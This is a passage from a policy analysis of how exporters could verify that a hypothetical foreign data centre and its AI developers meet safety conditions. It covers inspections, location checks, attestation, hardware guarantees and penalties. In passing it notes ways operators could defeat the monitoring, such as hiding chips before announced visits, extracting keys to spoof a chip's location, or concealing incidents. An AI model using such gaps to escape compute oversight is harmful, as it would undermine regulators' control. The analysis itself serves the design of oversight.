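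1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent

The sample has to be random, though, and the visit should come at short notice. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a site operator with plenty of warning can move whatever they want to hide.

Between visits, a supplier could check the chips' locations remotely. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server sends a chip a request and gets a reply within that time, the chip can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines such response times with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

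Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use this software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, and the Tarsian operator would be one. Nvidia also plans to check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). But Nvidia gave no start date, and CSET estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*). Such checks could show that a chip has moved to another continent, but not that it has moved to a warehouse across town.

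Congress may soon make some check of this kind compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the Act's supporters needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, it was not yet law. The version that a House committee passed in March would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods that include periodic audits and signals from the chip.

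The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

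### Hardware that vouches for a model

A developer could get one model approved and then sell a different one, so the evaluator needs proof that the two are the same. Some Nvidia chips can already provide a version of this proof through a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only approved code and keeps its data hidden from everyone else. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code and weights it is running. The evaluator compares the attestation from the test with one from the public service.

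Simple versions might satisfy a Tarsian regulator that mainly worries about a careless company. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-equipped state. Chips that attest to their location have the same weakness, since anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

Stronger hardware exists mostly as designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, though they expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research. The Tarsian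 site's H100s would need such an addition, and until they had it, inspectors would have to register and monitor them by other means.

Building the processors would require oversight of its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest opening and examining one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

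They would therefore add other safeguards, such as cameras in the factory and random assignment of devices to customers.

The duties differ a good deal in how well a supplier could check them.

| Duty | What works now | What is still mostly a design |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large training runs | Billing records, inspections, limits on connections | Repeating part of a run in a data centre that both sides trust |
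| Evaluating models | Outside and embedded evaluators, simple attestation | Attestation that a state can't defeat |
| Reporting incidents | Interviews, whistleblowers, complaints from victims | Hardware records of everything a model did |
| Securing weights | Audits, attempted thefts | Tamper-proof casings for whole clusters |

Incident reporting is the hardest to check, because a developer that reports no incidents may have had none or may have concealed them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim. A junior engineer at the Tarsian developer would probably know about a serious accident, so the licence should protect anyone who reports one to the regulator.

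None of these methods can fix a poor evaluation. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is too young to verify many of the properties governments would care about.

### Penalties, and chips already in the rack

If one of the two developers skips its evaluation, the operator can cut off its access within hours. This punishes the company at fault without affecting the hospitals. But the developer can move to another provider if it has kept a copy of its weights, and regulators elsewhere may not know why it left, so the provider countries would need to share the names of suspended customers. A suspension also costs the operator its $7.2 million a month, so this penalty is weak if the operator helped to hide the breach.

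In that case BIS can refuse to license the operator's next shipment, but this matters little to an operator that already has all 20,000 chips and no plans to expand. BIS has the most leverage before the first delivery, when no one has trained anything at the site. By the time a tenant finishes a dangerous model and conceals an accident, the operator may have everything it ordered.

Delivering the chips in stages would give BIS more to withhold. It could license 5,000 and then release another 5,000 every six months if the site's record was good. The operator would wait 18 months for its full order and would count the rent lost in the meantime as a cost of the condition. After the last batch, though, BIS would again have only replacements and newer chips to withhold.

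Suspending support affects chips that are already installed. The operator needs spare parts, repairs and software updates, and it may want the commercial benefits of being an official Nvidia partner. Nvidia has tied that status to joining its monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company can impose this penalty quickly, without the legal process a government would need. But Nvidia would be judging its own customers, and the damage would come slowly, as parts failed and software aged. Stopping security updates could also make model weights easier to steal.

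Governments have hesitated to use support in this way. The MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines in China. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. If Washington accommodates suppliers' servicing contracts in China, it would probably accommodate them in a partner country too.

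Chips that need regular permission to keep working at full capability, as in Gomes's proposal, would remove the problem of installed chips but would worry buyers. Aarne and Petrie warn that one group of countries could use flaws in such a mechanism to restrict another group's chips. Tarsia would have to consider what might happen to its hospitals during a trade dispute with Washington. It might accept the chips if an international body that included Tarsia controlled the renewals and could withhold them only for breaches of the published safety duties.
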